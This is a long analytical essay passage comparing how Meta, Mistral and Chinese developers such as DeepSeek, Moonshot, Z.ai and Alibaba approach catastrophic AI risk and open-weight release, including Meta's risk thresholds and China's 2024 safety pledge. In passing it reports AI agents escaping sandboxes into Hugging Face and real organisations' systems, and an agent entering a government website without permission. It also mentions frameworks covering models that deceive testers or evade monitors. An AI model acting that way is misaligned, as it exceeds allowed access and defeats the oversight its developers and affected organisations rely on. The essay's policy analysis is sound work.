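- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could currently bring it about, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

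Eight outcomes meet Meta's criteria. Three involve computers: much cheaper attacks that cause large-scale casualties or serious financial loss, automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a huge scale. Three involve chemical and biological weapons: known medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with little or moderate skill, known high-impact weapons in the hands of experts, and new biological weapons with abilities that existing ones lack. The last two are losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Both concern loss of control, which Meta defines as people being unable to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI, with no feasible way to regain that ability.

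For each outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios, such as a small group without much training making a known weapon. It then lists the abilities a model would need to help, and tests for them before adding safeguards. The results place the model at one of three levels:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not "substantially contribute" to any scenario, meaning it would not be a material factor in one. Meta can release it.
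- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta can release it only after showing that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a scenario, or releasing it would "uniquely enable" one and no safeguard could prevent that. Meta must also control the risk before it develops the model further.

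Under the framework, Meta judges open and closed releases by the same levels but tests them differently. It assumes that an attacker can only send requests to a closed model but can also retrain an open one. Testers therefore have to train an open model further on dangerous skills to find out how capable a determined user could make it, and its safeguards have to withstand similar retraining.

### One model, two decisions

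Suppose Meta trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which brings it under the framework. Testers start with simple hacking puzzles in several categories. The cut-off is 75% on pass@10, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten independent attempts. If every puzzle were equally hard, a model could reach the cut-off by succeeding on only 13% of attempts, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75.

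The model's best category score is 70%. As a closed assistant, it is below the cut-off, so its cyber risk is moderate and it needs no more hacking tests. Because Meta is also considering releasing the weights, testers fine-tune a copy on hacking problems, and the score rises to 84%. The model's cyber risk for open release is now provisionally "high", and Meta cannot release the weights until harder tests are complete.

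One of these is a simulated corporate network with ordinary defences. In one of ten attempts, the fine-tuned model breaks in, moves from machine to machine and reaches its target without setting off an alarm. One such success is enough to confirm "high", according to the framework's example.

Before releasing the weights, Meta must now show that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The filters and account checks on its servers don't protect downloaded copies, and a few days of fine-tuning might undo any refusals trained into the model. If so, Meta must keep the weights private unless it can remove the dangerous skill itself, perhaps by retraining the model on different data. The Chief AI Officer could still approve the closed assistant the same day, assuming the biological and loss-of-control tests raise no further concerns.

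The framework does not ban open release, but its most important consequence for an open-weight developer is that open release becomes much harder to justify once a model is dangerous without its safeguards.

### What each version changed

| | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
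| "High" | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| "Critical" | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Main test for "critical" | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario | Further development could substantially contribute to one |
| Baseline for "net new" harm | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
| Who approves release | A leadership team | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
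| Public reporting | Model cards and research papers | A detailed risk report for each frontier release |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". The new version drops the labels "stop" and "do not release", which suggests the opposite, but those labels were always stricter than the rules beneath them. The 2025 version also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The 2026 version covers more dangers, and a model can now reach the top level without being indispensable to an attack. The cyber scenarios are broader too, because the target is now a network with typical security instead of a fully patched company network with state-of-the-art security.

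In 2025 Meta said it would restrict a critical model to "a small number of experts" and pause development while it investigated. In the 2026 version, it promises only "heightened access controls" and says development may continue when the risks are "within acceptable levels".

Meta first applied the second version to the closed Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for use within the Meta AI assistant, and Meta said the model lacked the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks. In June, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assigned the same risk levels to a variant that reasons for longer and uses several cooperating agents.

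By October Meta had renamed the rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model, after its extra safety training, met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement doesn't explain what else changed in the rules. The board's role was new, since the April version left approval to two executives. Meta published the weights on the day of the announcement, with detailed results in the model's documentation, and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so outsiders could download the model before they could read that report.

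### Moving baselines and high thresholds

If developers measure a new model's danger against models that are already public, they may judge each release acceptable even as the total risk grows. Each model might help an attacker only slightly more than the last, but after ten releases the attacker would have much more help. The 2025 framework was open to this objection because its baseline of "existing tools and resources" could include other companies' AI.

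The 2026 version partly fixes the problem. An outcome now counts as new if people could not achieve it without general-purpose AI, so a rival's dangerous model no longer removes that outcome from Meta's list. But the framework also relies on uplift studies, which compare people who have the new model with people who don't, and it lets the second group use "existing AI models". If a Chinese open model already gave the second group good advice on making a weapon, Meta's model might show little uplift. Meta can defend this as the right way to measure what its own release would add, but it has not explained what would stop the baseline from rising.

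The thresholds are also lenient. For models above the moderate level, one of Meta's example criteria is that the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of biological questions, and 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get around its training. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might meet this criterion while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests that use these tricks. Meta describes the figures as illustrative, may raise them for riskier models and also requires other evidence, but 40% is low even for an illustration.

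For models at the critical level, the most dangerous, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its promise for the less dangerous "high" level has no such qualification.

### Planning for a danger LeCun calls unreal

In November 2026, a month after LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that AI could eventually escape human control and called for urgent action on safety (Sunil, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). The April framework had made the chief AI officer responsible for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. Zuckerberg's view is somewhere between LeCun's and Wang's. He takes the danger seriously enough to plan for it, but expects much of the protection to come from competition among many AI systems.

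Meta's plan also doesn't cover the full danger. The April version sets thresholds for models that deceive their testers or evade their monitors. But it classes as "emerging" the threat of an AI that copies its own weights, gathers resources or breaks out of containment, which Meta did not yet know how to test rigorously. Three months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face.

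The threshold on monitoring raises a further problem for an open-weight developer. Meta says that loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, and its main remedies are better detection and continued monitoring. Meta can monitor Muse Wonder on its own servers, but it can't monitor a copy of Muse Spark Open running on two Mac Studios in someone's house, a use Meta advertises.

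## Mistral's position on extreme risk and European independence

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the most extreme AI risks "science fiction" in February 2026, while Meta was writing rules on loss of control of AI. LeCun used the same phrase eight months later. Mensch founded the Paris company in 2023 with Guillaume Lample, now its chief scientist, and Timothée Lacroix, its chief technology officer. Lample and Lacroix had both worked on Meta's first Llama model. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, the three founders began talking in 2021 because they were frustrated by the industry's turn towards closed models.

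Mensch largely agrees with LeCun about extinction risk, but he says less about how intelligence works and more about who gains from the warnings. Mistral sells to European governments and companies that don't want to depend on American AI, and much of his thinking about safety starts from that dependence.

### A model as a programming language

Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, would explain in detail how to make a bomb, which Llama and ChatGPT refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told a conference in October 2023, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best route to safety was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it what not to answer. He placed responsibility on whoever built an application on the model, but accepted that model makers should supply tools for adding limits. The researcher Röttger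 objected in 404 Media that Mistral's announcement did not mention safety, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped safety tests or withheld the results.

In May 2024 Mensch told TIME that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models: "I only see benefits." He argued that the abilities of Mistral's models were predictable and that the safest operating systems and security software were already open source. He also compared a model to the programming language C, a neutral tool that nobody bans even though people write malicious software in it. Asked whether he could imagine a model whose abilities would make him withhold the weights, he answered, "Not in the foreseeable future." Mistral was already withholding the weights of some of its best models, but it did so to earn revenue.

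The comparison with C is weaker than it looks. A C compiler translates malicious code for someone who already knows how to write it, whereas Mistral 7B gave instructions for making a bomb. Making the application builder responsible also works only when the builder is a business with a reputation and a legal address. Someone who downloads a model to hurt people is the application builder, and won't add the limits.

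Mensch was equally dismissive of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said in an interview quoted in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024). He added that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in it. His description may fit some enthusiasts, but whether machines can do most human work is not a religious question. In the same interview, Mensch said that AI would force workers to retrain within about two years.

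### The 2023 campaign on the EU AI Act

Mistral applied its argument about responsibility to the European Union's AI Act, which was then being finalized. The act had begun by regulating uses of AI, with stricter rules for a system that screens job applicants than for one that recommends films. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted requirements for the general-purpose models underlying such systems. Mistral argued that the law should regulate only what people did with the models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a Mistral co-founder, warned that the act could "kill" the company.

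In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar position. They proposed that model developers bind themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

Mistral got part of what it wanted in the deal that negotiators reached that December. The act does regulate general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce "systemic" risks even if they publish the weights. Developers of free and open models below that level are exempt from most of the documentation duties.

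Five months later, Mensch told TIME that the act was "very workable", because Mistral already documented and evaluated its models. Either the lobbying had removed the threat or O had overstated it. Mensch still worried about having to disclose information about training data, since the way Mistral selected and treated its data was a large part of what it owned. The open-source worldview would favour disclosure, but Mistral had a commercial reason to resist it.

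The campaign also lost Mistral some goodwill. After it announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had argued to them for European independence while being close to a large American company all along. Mensch responded to such doubts by saying that Mistral used several cloud providers and depended on none of them.

Mistral was still asking for changes in April 2026, when its playbook for Europe called on the EU to remove overlaps between its digital laws, define the thresholds for systemic risk, and delay each new rule until the standards for meeting it exist. These requests are for clearer and lighter administration, and Mistral says they would leave the goals of the rules intact.

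### From "science fiction" to "negligence"

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international body for AI modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just published an essay on dangers that included biological weapons. Mensch, Mistral's CEO, responded in an interview with Le Monde that warnings about extreme risks were "mostly distraction tactics". He said the real near-term risk was "massive influence on how people think and how they vote", and that the companies warning of extinction were the ones with the tools to exert that influence. He had already warned of an "information oligopoly", in which a few AI assistants become "thought control instruments".

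This is a serious worry, and open models help with part of it because people would have more assistants to choose from. They help less with deliberate propaganda, since a propagandist can also download a model and run it unmonitored. Mensch also left open the possibility of extreme risks later, saying they were "still" science fiction and speaking of the near future.

By June he was describing the warnings as a sales technique, the "marketing of fear". According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he thought OpenAI and Anthropic, which were asking for regulation, simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that on 15 September, as calls to slow AI down multiplied in the United States, Mistral accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position.

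Two weeks later he made a different accusation, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the American debate "has been a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models got out of a test and into an organisation's real systems, and an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission.

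The new charge, negligence, fits badly with the older ones. It implies that the products are especially dangerous, which they aren't if the warnings are only marketing. Mensch can reconcile the two by separating agents that break into websites, which he accepts as real, from machines that wipe out humanity, which he does not. But people who fear loss of control see the first as early evidence of how the second could happen, and he has not explained where he draws the line. In October he was still playing down apocalyptic risks, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He also boasted that Mistral's new model could work on its own "for hours and hours".

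### Lample and Lacroix

Mensch's co-founders don't talk about AGI as he did in 2024. Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope's Comments Are a Big Problem* quotes Lample as saying in May 2026 that "AGI or superintelligence" would probably arrive "very soon". He expected it to bring scientific breakthroughs, perhaps a cure for cancer, and warned that Europe would suffer badly without access to it. Lample fears being without superintelligence, so he may agree with Mensch about extinction while disagreeing with Mensch's old view that AGI is a matter of faith. But if superintelligence is close enough to plan a continent's security around, it is hard to dismiss its dangers as too remote to discuss.

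Lacroix is more practical than either. On The MAD Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley*, recorded after Mistral released its Large 3 model in December 2025, he said AGI mattered because better systems could do more. But he added that even if he had AGI on his servers that day, no large bank would be happy to let it control everything, so building the means to govern such a system was as important as making it more capable. He has also said that agents' permissions, especially permission to change things rather than just read them, keep him up at night.

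This is closer to safety researchers' concerns than anything Mensch said in 2024, although Lacroix presents it as a condition for selling to banks. He said Mistral runs coding agents in sandboxes, but that an agent "you're not expecting" to take much action may not need a full sandbox. This is a weakness in his method, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a route their designers had not expected them to use.

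### Containment, and who does the containing

Mensch now says something similar about agents. "When you give them a lot of tools, those systems are very dynamic," he told CNBC, so they can do things nobody expects. Companies need ways to contain their agents, and Mistral supplies its business customers with systems to monitor them.

In 2024 Mensch defended open release partly because he considered a model's abilities predictable. He could say that they still are, and that only the behaviour of an agent with many tools is unpredictable. But anyone who downloads a model can give it as many tools as they like. Mistral's monitoring protects customers who buy it and want to use it. Mensch told TIME that for clients who want full control, Mistral hands over the software "and then we disappear from the loop". A careful bank can then contain the model itself, but when Mistral publishes a model's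 weights, it doesn't know who the users are.

Mistral's CEO has also changed his position on misuse. In May 2026 he warned France against letting Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, scan its military code for flaws. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO* reported him saying that modern models can find vulnerabilities and orchestrate attacks, and that models from outside the United States could find similar weaknesses. A programming language such as C has no such abilities. He concluded that France should avoid a dependence it would struggle to reverse, not that developers should be more careful about which models they publish.

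### How independence makes openness a security argument

Mensch thinks the main security problem is that somebody else can switch the AI off. He expects AI to become as necessary as electricity, and told WIRED that buyers need several sources "so that nobody can turn you off". In an October 2026 essay, described in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that the owner of a closed model sets its price, decides which uses to allow and chooses which versions stay available. The owner's government can also interfere. A European hospital or ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is protected from all of this.

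In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted the distribution of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the danger of relying on American models was no longer hypothetical. The Next Web wrote that the episode turned Mistral's talking point into "a procurement argument". Mensch said that week that Mistral existed to keep AI "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations".

A foreign president cannot cut off a hospital's access to a model it has downloaded, and Mensch considers only this benefit. Critics of open weights worry that, for the same reason, a developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model after learning that it helps people make weapons.

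The argument is also a weaker case for openness than he suggests. A customer needs its own copy of the weights to be safe from a shutdown, but those weights do not have to be public. Mistral could deliver a private copy to the French army or a bank and publish nothing. A customer who wants published weights could be just as independent of Washington with a Chinese model, so the argument favours Mistral only if buyers also care where a model was made.

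Downloading a model does not bring full independence either. Lacroix admitted that Europe has no equivalent of the American chips that Mistral's models run on. "Today it's really about getting control where we can," he said in June 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *'Getting control where we can'*). He was also milder than Mensch about the United States, saying that Mistral aimed to be a global company that customers see as neutral. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets out plans for up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030.

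Some European leaders doubt that the continent needs its own frontier models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argues that the gains come from using the best AI, not building it. Mensch replies that Europe would then get "leftovers", as he says it did with the internet. He says Europe spends more than €260 billion a year on American cloud services and software.

### Defence work and the Pope

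Mistral works for armies, the customers to whom independence matters most. ActuIA's *Guillaume Lample* page notes that AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, signed a partnership with the company in April 2025, and France has since arranged for its armed forces to use Mistral's models. Lacroix confirmed on the podcast that a robotics team at Mistral works with defence partners on AI for drones. He said that small models with one well-defined job suit this work because control is critical and the user must be able to validate the system.

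In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed" in an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. Mensch answered that Mistral was "all for peace", but that Europe's adversaries were using AI and so "we do need to have our own capabilities". Gizmodo joked that Europe was catching up in "state-of-the-art fearmongering", and pointed out that American companies say the same about China.

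Mensch's reply is an ordinary argument for deterrence, which many people accept for other weapons. It is a poor argument for open weights, because adversaries can download them too. His reasoning about defence therefore supports keeping the most militarily useful models private, which conflicts with his open-source argument for releasing them.

### Are safety warnings a bid for market control?

LeCun makes the same charge as Mensch more bluntly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to automate most of a spying campaign. LeCun responded that people who wanted to capture the regulators were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. In September 2026 David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their motive for slowing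 down was "purely altruistic".

The charge has some merit. The closed laboratories have kept building what they warn about, and they would gain from some laws even if they proposed them in good faith. For example, OpenAI could comply with a law that required every developer to monitor how people use its models and to withdraw a faulty one within a day, but an open-weight developer could not, however careful it was. The essay on "full AI communism" by OpenAI's Dean Ball also shows that at least one senior person there regards open models as an economic threat.

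Anthropic denies that it wants open models banned. This answers the strongest accusation against it, but not the weaker one that it supports rules that would make open release impossible without explicitly banning it.

Some of what closed laboratories do is hard to explain as marketing. The day before Mensch's CNBC interview, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model did not meet its safety standards, and it earns nothing from a cancelled product. An Anthropic researcher resigned that month and said AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". *L'appel d'un ingénieur pour ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reported that a leading Anthropic engineer put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next few years above 10%. Few companies would choose to advertise with that claim, even though frightening claims can make a product sound powerful.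 Hinton and Bengio give similar warnings and have no closed model to protect.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it has something to sell, but that motive is a reason to check the claim. Hugging Face announced the July break-in itself, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's word that it happened. Forecasts of extinction are much harder to check, so it is reasonable to give less weight to forecasters with something to sell.

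Mensch also has a commercial interest in promoting openness and European independence. He told French lawmakers in May 2026 that Mistral aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year and made about 75% of its sales in Europe, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. In 2023 he told the Sifted conference that many Europeans would not want to rely on American suppliers, and that this was something "we are willing to exploit". Goldman's *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (2025) presented openness as Mistral's way to beat richer competitors. In a July 2026 post that also promoted Mistral's products, Mensch warned businesses that closed suppliers gain "immense leverage" over them. Stan's *Mistral CEO* (2026) found some basis for his claims about data but none for his suggestion that suppliers use what they learn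 to choose which customers to compete with.

His marketing also uses fear. The playbook warns of surveillance and the erosion of democratic freedoms, and the October essay predicts a dependence "unprecedented in the history of civilizations". These warnings would be suspect by his own standard, but it is fairer to check them than to dismiss them, and the American restrictions in June showed that at least part of the danger was real.

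Mensch said in October that Mistral was only months from catching up with the American laboratories, and the company has no plans to slow down. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that a closed laboratory's decision to hold back a dangerous model protects people only until an open model matches it. If Mensch is right about the timing, Mistral will soon have to decide whether to publish a model as capable as those he accuses his rivals of handling negligently.

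## What Chinese open-weight developers say about catastrophic risk

Chinese developers have said much less about catastrophic risk than about why they publish their weights. In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent nearly four hours telling investors how the company would build artificial general intelligence. The dangers of building it never came up, according to *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Six months earlier, however, a DeepSeek colleague had told a conference that technology companies would one day have to act as "guardians of humanity".

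None of the leaders of the four Chinese companies seems to have publicly disputed that AI poses an extinction risk. LeCun and Mensch have, but they were answering Western critics who wanted to restrict open models. The Chinese leaders may take the risk seriously, or they may be silent because they face less of that pressure, are politically cautious, or aren't interested in the question.

### Why DeepSeek publishes its weights

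Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and set up DeepSeek in 2023. That May he said in an interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), that the company would share most of its training results. He wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models, and did not want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology.

A year later he gave other reasons, in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, because secrecy gives only a temporary lead when a technology moves this fast. OpenAI had kept its models closed, and others were catching up anyway. He argued that rivals could not copy a team that had learned how to innovate. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work, he said, and the company earns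 respect, which helps it attract them.

He also had a national reason for openness. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from applying other people's inventions, and that China should now contribute "instead of freeriding". He thought Nvidia's lead in chips came from a Western technical community, not one company, and that Chinese chipmakers struggled because they had no such community. He said DeepSeek would stay open because building a strong technical ecosystem mattered more to him than guarding secrets.

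By 2026 DeepSeek was raising its first outside money, about 50 billion yuan, and Liang had to explain to investors why it gave its product away. The record of that meeting is unofficial, and The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, which translates part of it, warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording. But the state-owned outlet Yicai also reported the meeting, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, and ChinaTalk says the leak reportedly made Liang so angry that he paused a new funding round. The substance is probably genuine, even if the wording is unreliable in places.

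The fullest English version of the transcript is in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026). Liang says DeepSeek will keep publishing its models, perhaps including its strongest, because he sees no benefit in closed source. He does not expect to lose revenue, since running a large model cheaply is "very very hard" and many customers will pay DeepSeek to do it. He hopes other companies will deploy his models and says he would gladly help Alibaba, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Moonshot do better. He also says DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs itself and doesn't hold back a better one.

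DeepSeek's model is hard to run, which protects the company's revenue much better than it protects the public. A commercial rival has to serve many people at a low price, but an attacker needs only one working copy and could rent the machines to run it.

### What DeepSeek has said about danger

Liang told the investors that the next problem to solve was continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after training, as an employee does. He said that once a model can do this, it can do research by itself and develop its own successor. He did not expect a single moment of transition, but thought progress could become "non-linear" as AI sped up AI research. DeepSeek was already choosing what to build partly based on whether it would help its researchers build the next version, an approach he considered the fastest route to AGI.

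Zuckerberg worried that this same process might make one system more powerful than everyone else combined. Liang presented it as a research plan. Investors asked him about continual learning and self-improving models, but none of the questions The Lowdown translated was about the dangers. In 2024, ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety or the stakes for humanity, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity".

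The clearest warning from anyone at DeepSeek came in November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* of the session names the company's speaker as Victor Chen, who described three stages. For the next three to five years, he said, people and AI would accomplish more together than either could alone, and technology companies should be "evangelists" who make AI cheap and easy to use. In five to ten years, as AI began to take jobs, the companies should be "whistleblowers" and tell the public which skills would lose their value. In ten to twenty years, AI might replace most jobs and disrupt the social order, and the companies would have to be guardians who "at a minimum" protected human safety.

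Chen said this was not alarmism. Earlier machines had assisted human intelligence, Chen argued, but people were now inventing intelligence itself, which could become smarter than humans and a "subject in society". On whether anyone could slow it down, Chen said "Not really," because some company would always push ahead. Chen also said that companies would make exceptional profits from AI by capturing the value of the labour it replaced, so one could measure the success of the AI revolution by how many jobs it eliminated.

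Chen's speech was far gloomier about the long run than anything Mensch or LeCun has said, which is odd coming from a company that is trying to bring about the change he described. But most of it concerned unemployment. Chen did not mention engineered epidemics or cyberattacks, or describe how AI might escape human control, so the speech is at best a partial statement on catastrophic risk. It was also one employee's view, and Liang did not repeat it to the investors.

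Chen also did not explain how an open-weight company would guard anyone. DeepSeek could still warn the public, as a whistleblower does, but it can't restrict or switch off copies that people have downloaded. At the same event, Chen praised open release for making innovation more accessible and bringing in feedback, but did not mention this drawback.

### Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, talks about AGI much as Liang does. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* quotes him comparing it to the far side of the moon, which is mysterious and challenging "yet full of potential". He expresses curiosity in this remark but doesn't address catastrophic risk.

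Moonshot has a clearer business reason for openness. Krywko describes how publishing Kimi K3's weights let the company, which was short of computing power, benefit from other companies' machines. But K3's licence is less welcoming to competitors than Liang is. Willison notes that a business selling access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets such a business keep everything it earns. Moonshot is straightforward about the difference and calls K3 "open weight", not "open source".

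Moonshot reported in October that it had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more informative about its approach to misuse than its founder's metaphors are.

Z.ai has made more formal promises about severe risk than the other three. In May 2024, then called Zhipu, it was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which also led Meta to write its safety framework. In 2026 it delayed publishing GLM-5.4's weights for what it called safety hardening. These steps don't show what its leaders expect from very advanced AI, but by taking them the company at least conceded that a model can need extra work before release.

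Alibaba's Qwen team seems to have said the least about severe risk, although its models may be the most widely used. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, joined Yang and Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists open versus closed models, business models and the rivalry with the United States among the subjects discussed.

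### Pride, chips and the fear of monopoly

Meinhardt and colleagues found motives across the Chinese industry that resemble Liang's. Researchers told them, or argued publicly, that open release earns credibility in the global AI community and that a large community of users produces further advances. Competition then leads other companies to release their models too. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Licences also loosened. Alibaba restricted some of its Qwen 2.5 models to research in 2024, but a year later it released Qwen3 on terms that allow almost any use.

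Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a company may download a model many times or serve millions of people from a single copy.

The shortage of advanced chips also encourages openness. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that bans on chip shipments were. A developer that can't get enough chips to serve all its potential customers loses less by letting other firms serve some of them. Mensch worries that Washington might cut Europe off from American models, while Liang is already cut off from advanced chips. Publishing weights does not restore that supply, but he hopes it will help build the community of engineers that Chinese chips need.

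Liang comes closest to Zuckerberg and Mensch in his 2023 remark about monopoly. He returned to the subject in 2026, telling investors that OpenAI had thought it could "monopolize the world" but would meet challengers, including Chinese companies willing to take less profit. But his argument is narrower than theirs and is mainly about price. If good models are cheap, he argues, no company can charge whatever it likes for intelligence. Zuckerberg thinks that many powerful AI systems would keep one another in check, so he sees wide access as a safety measure. Mensch wants customers to have a model that nobody can switch off.

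The political version of the argument came from outside the AI industry. At Wuzhen, Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called it "a huge risk" if AI's advantages ended up with a few companies that used them to push others around. Feng had grown more optimistic because of DeepSeek, an open-source company that charged a fraction of the usual price, and called it "a Chinese answer". (The transcript gives Chen the next sentence, about empowering ordinary people and not just a few companies. It comes in the middle of Feng's two-part answer, so it is probably Feng's.)

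If open models turn out to be dangerous, Zuckerberg would have to reconsider his case for openness, because he claims that it makes people safer. A Chinese company would still have good reasons to publish, such as pride, recruitment and foreign customers, so the case for caution would have to rest on something else. Those reasons can also weaken once a company has won its reputation and customers. It may then find that it earns more from a closed model, as Alibaba may have concluded about Qwen4-Max.

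### What 17 companies promised in December 2024

The main collective statement on severe risk is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, signed in December 2024 by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu and Huawei. An industry alliance led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it.

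*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the text with the Seoul commitments. The table is based on that comparison and adds how each promise relates to severe risk.

| Promise | China, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | Bearing on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack one's own models to find severe threats ("red-teaming") | Yes | Yes | Direct, if "severe" covers weapons and loss of control |
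| Disclose what models can and cannot do | Yes | Yes | Could bring a dangerous ability to light |
| Create internal structures responsible for security | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether they can stop a release |
| Protect data and critical infrastructure | Yes | In less detail | Guards against theft and sabotage |
| Take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects | Yes | No specific line | Direct, but "appropriate" could mean very little |
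| Support research on the risks of large models | Yes | Yes | Indirect |
| Set red lines, and decide what to do if a model crosses them | No | Yes | The most direct |

The Seoul commitments are mainly about red lines, and without them the other promises have much less force. Suppose a company's testers discover that its new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have decided whether that ability is intolerable and what it will do about it. Under the Chinese commitments, it could report the finding, publish the weights with a warning and still claim to have complied.

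Singer suggests an economic reason for the omission. Beijing wanted AI to boost growth and was trying to reassure companies that it would not repeat its recent crackdown on the technology industry. Companies might have seen red lines as a step toward another crackdown.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies, though the boundary is blurred. In China, the word also appears in official phrases for national and political security. A company that promises to test its models for *anquan* could therefore mean that it will check whether they help people make weapons, whether hackers can steal data from them, or whether they contradict the Communist Party. The official English version of the pledge translates the word as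 "safety and security", which doesn't clarify which of these tests are meant.

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers in the pledge. Some of the pledge's wording is identical to the Seoul commitments, which suggests that its drafters worked from them. Singer also sees a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risk. Industry pledges from the same alliance have become law before, when its 2019 and 2020 recommendations formed the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms.

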